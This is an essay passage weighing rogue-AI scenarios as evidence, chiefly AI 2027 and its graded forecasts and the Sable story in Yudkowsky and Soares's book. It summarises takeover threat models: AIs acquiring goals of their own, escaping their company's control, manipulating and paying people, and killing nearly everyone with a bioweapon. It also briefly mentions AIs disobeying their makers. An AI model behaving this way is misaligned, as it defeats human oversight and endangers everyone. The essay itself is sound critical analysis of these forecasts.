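Jones didn't publish his estimate of how likely any of *Colossus* was. Some recent writers of rogue AI stories have published theirs, so readers can compare the story with the judgement behind it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. China steals OpenBrain's model, and by the end of 2027 OpenBrain's AI is far better than people at every mental task and has acquired goals of its own. In one ending, the company and the US government race on, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, they slow down by a few months, switch to a safer design and survive. The team published forecasts alongside the story, covering computing power, the dates and speed of progress, and the goals such AIs might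 have.

Eli Lifland, one of the team, explained the story's purpose in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). People had often said that AI might take over, but they hadn't worked out what this would look like. A concrete version gives critics something to disagree with, feels more pressing than an abstract argument, and is easier to read to the end. That last advantage only helps to persuade. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, which can't have made the events any more probable.

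The team also learned something by trying for a while to write a good ending in which people had more than two or three months to make the AI safe. Lifland says they couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because countries would have had to behave in ways the team found hard to believe. This resembles Garber's kind of learning, since they noticed what their own assumptions about the race with China implied. It is modest evidence about the world, because there may be a solution that these few people didn't think of.

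Lifland says the team tried to choose the most likely version of the most important developments, but had to fill in many other details that they knew were improbable. He recalls giving the particular goals of the AI in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. He also puts the chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone at less than half. A reader who trusted Lifland completely, and treated the two questions as independent, would therefore give at most about 10 per cent to an AI that had those goals and killed everyone, even assuming that AIs do end up with the wrong goals. Such a reader should adopt the team's probabilities rather than believe the plot.

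A story that takes the most likely option at every step would be unrealistic. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one, even though the chance of at least one in three years is about 67 per cent. He thinks his team may have included too few strange events, but critics could easily have mocked each one the team added.

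The date in the title caused the most confusion. When the team began writing, 2027 was Daniel Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought there was an even chance of AI that could match the best human experts. By publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They kept 2027 because it was still about the most likely single year, which can come well before the median when the remaining probability is spread over many later years. Lifland adds that moving the plot by a year would have been a lot of work. Readers can't see this from the story, and many took 2027 for a confident prediction. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team's organisation, the AI Futures Project, complains that newspapers later exaggerated the change in its views by comparing its old most likely year with its new medians.

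Other critics examined the forecasts, including one who writes as titotal and found faults in the model behind the dates. Lifland says the team corrected some of them, but he rejects the criticism that the whole exercise has little value. Readers could have this argument because the model was public, whereas critics of *Colossus* have nothing comparable to check.

People may act on a story even when it is clearly labelled as one. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published a scenario set in 2028, in which AI has replaced so many office workers that American unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent. Gizmodo's *An AI Thought Experiment on Substack Is Sending The Stock Market Spiraling* describes it as a thought experiment that reads like fiction. Share prices fell, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market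 dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Some sellers may have been reasonable, since a trader who expects others to panic has a reason to sell even if the story is worthless as evidence.

### How the predictions have fared

*AI 2027* made dated predictions, so people can score it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that by early 2026 its measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of its descriptions were on schedule. *Checking in on AI-2027* looked at a single prediction, about a test of how well AI uses a computer. Some of the results were:

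| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on a test of repairing software by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 65% on a test of using a computer by August 2025 | 62% in late September, 70% in early October |
| Leading company earning $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months ahead |

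The overall score depends on how one counts. The 65 per cent is an average over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75 per cent, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. *AI 2027 Tracker* sorted 53 predictions and rated 27 confirmed, ahead or on track and 4 behind. But it put the other 22 under "emerging" or "not yet testable", and it has no category for failed predictions.

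How the real world compares with the story also depends on when one looks. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI was speeding up research much less than it did in the story, partly because the team had overestimated the effect in early 2025. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to 2035. Later that year METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic and estimated that its models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed by then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which put the real world five months ahead of the story. They now expect an AI that outperforms the best human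 AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

That estimate has wide margins. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate when it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. Even so, the story predicted the result better than the team's own later model did. Less than three months before, the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 at under 4 per cent. If a rival model had put it at 20 per cent, the result would favour the rival by at least five to one. Anyone who cites the result in support of the story should also count it against the forecasts the same people published in between.

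### Why the misses have to count

A small calculation shows how much difference it makes to leave out failures. Suppose that a team either understands AI well, so that each of its predictions has a 70 per cent chance of coming true, or is mostly guessing, so that each has a 40 per cent chance. Six of its ten predictions come true. Someone who counts only those six gets a likelihood ratio of

(0.7 ÷ 0.4)⁶ ≈ 29

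in favour of understanding. But each miss is twice as probable if the team is guessing (0.6 against 0.3), so four misses divide the ratio by 16 and leave about 1.8. The predictions in a real scenario also tend to succeed or fail together, which weakens the evidence further.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021 about the years up to 2026, has this kind of mixed record. He predicted that models would reason in steps, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that companies would spend $100 million to train a single model. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Alexander's blog, jokes that Kokotajlo got everything right and then lists exceptions. The export controls came in 2022, not 2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he had predicted. The record is still impressive, but readers can judge it better when the misses are listed too.

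A correct prediction is also stronger evidence of foresight if other people thought it unlikely. *AI 2027* describes a company that trains its model to follow a written set of rules, but the AI Futures Project concedes that this was already true when the story came out, so anyone would have predicted it. The story's success in predicting the speed of progress counts for more, because most people predicted that badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that forecasters with excellent records in world politics had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic.

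This doesn't carry over to everything else in the story. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026) argues that METR's findings are about how far AI can automate AI research. People who doubt that this leads quickly to an AI better than humans at everything usually expect something else to hold it up, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, and the findings don't bear on that. A speed-up in research also does little to support the story's claim that AIs will acquire goals of their own. Its likelihood ratio for that claim is close to 1, because someone who expects research to speed up but thinks AIs will go on doing as they are told would have predicted it too. Evidence of AIs disobeying their makers, such as the incidents of 2026, is more relevant, but it too comes from outside the story.

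### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eighteen years after his essay on fictional evidence, Yudkowsky included a story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares. In most of the book, they argue that nobody knows how to give a superhuman AI the aims its makers intend, and that an AI with other aims would kill everyone while pursuing them. Three chapters in the middle tell the story of Sable, an AI that escapes the control of the company that built it, releases a disease, and eventually remakes the earth for its own purposes.

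Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers that real events would not go the way Sable's story does. They think the outcome is much easier to predict than the route, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will end up. If they are right, the details that make Sable's story less probable don't make their main claim less probable, because Sable's route is only one of a great many that end in the same place. This is consistent with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2007, since he doesn't ask readers to treat Sable's story as a real case.

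But people can be sure about the ice cube because they have seen a lot of ice melt, and physicists can explain why it always does. Nobody has seen a superhuman AI escape. One story about one route can't show that the other routes end the same way, so the comparison with ice depends entirely on the book's argument about aims.

The story does help a reader who can't imagine how a program without hands could hurt anyone. Sable persuades and pays people to do things for it, which shows that such harm is possible if each step is believable. Alexander objected in a review that the plot relies on a sudden, invented technical breakthrough. A reader can test how much this matters by removing the breakthrough, as Dennett would. If Sable could do the same things after years of gradual improvement, the breakthrough only serves to start the plot. If it couldn't, because people would notice the danger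 and respond in time, the story supports a narrower conditional claim than the one in the book's title.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a claim about every case, and *AI 2027* contains an apparent exception. In the ending where the company slows down, people build a superhuman AI and live. If that ending is coherent, it refutes the idea that building one *must* kill everyone, by the same reasoning that lets Lewis's story of a beggar prove a possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this but answer that the ending is extremely improbable. Lifland himself says that the people in it were lucky, because they had too little time to be confident that their safer design would work.
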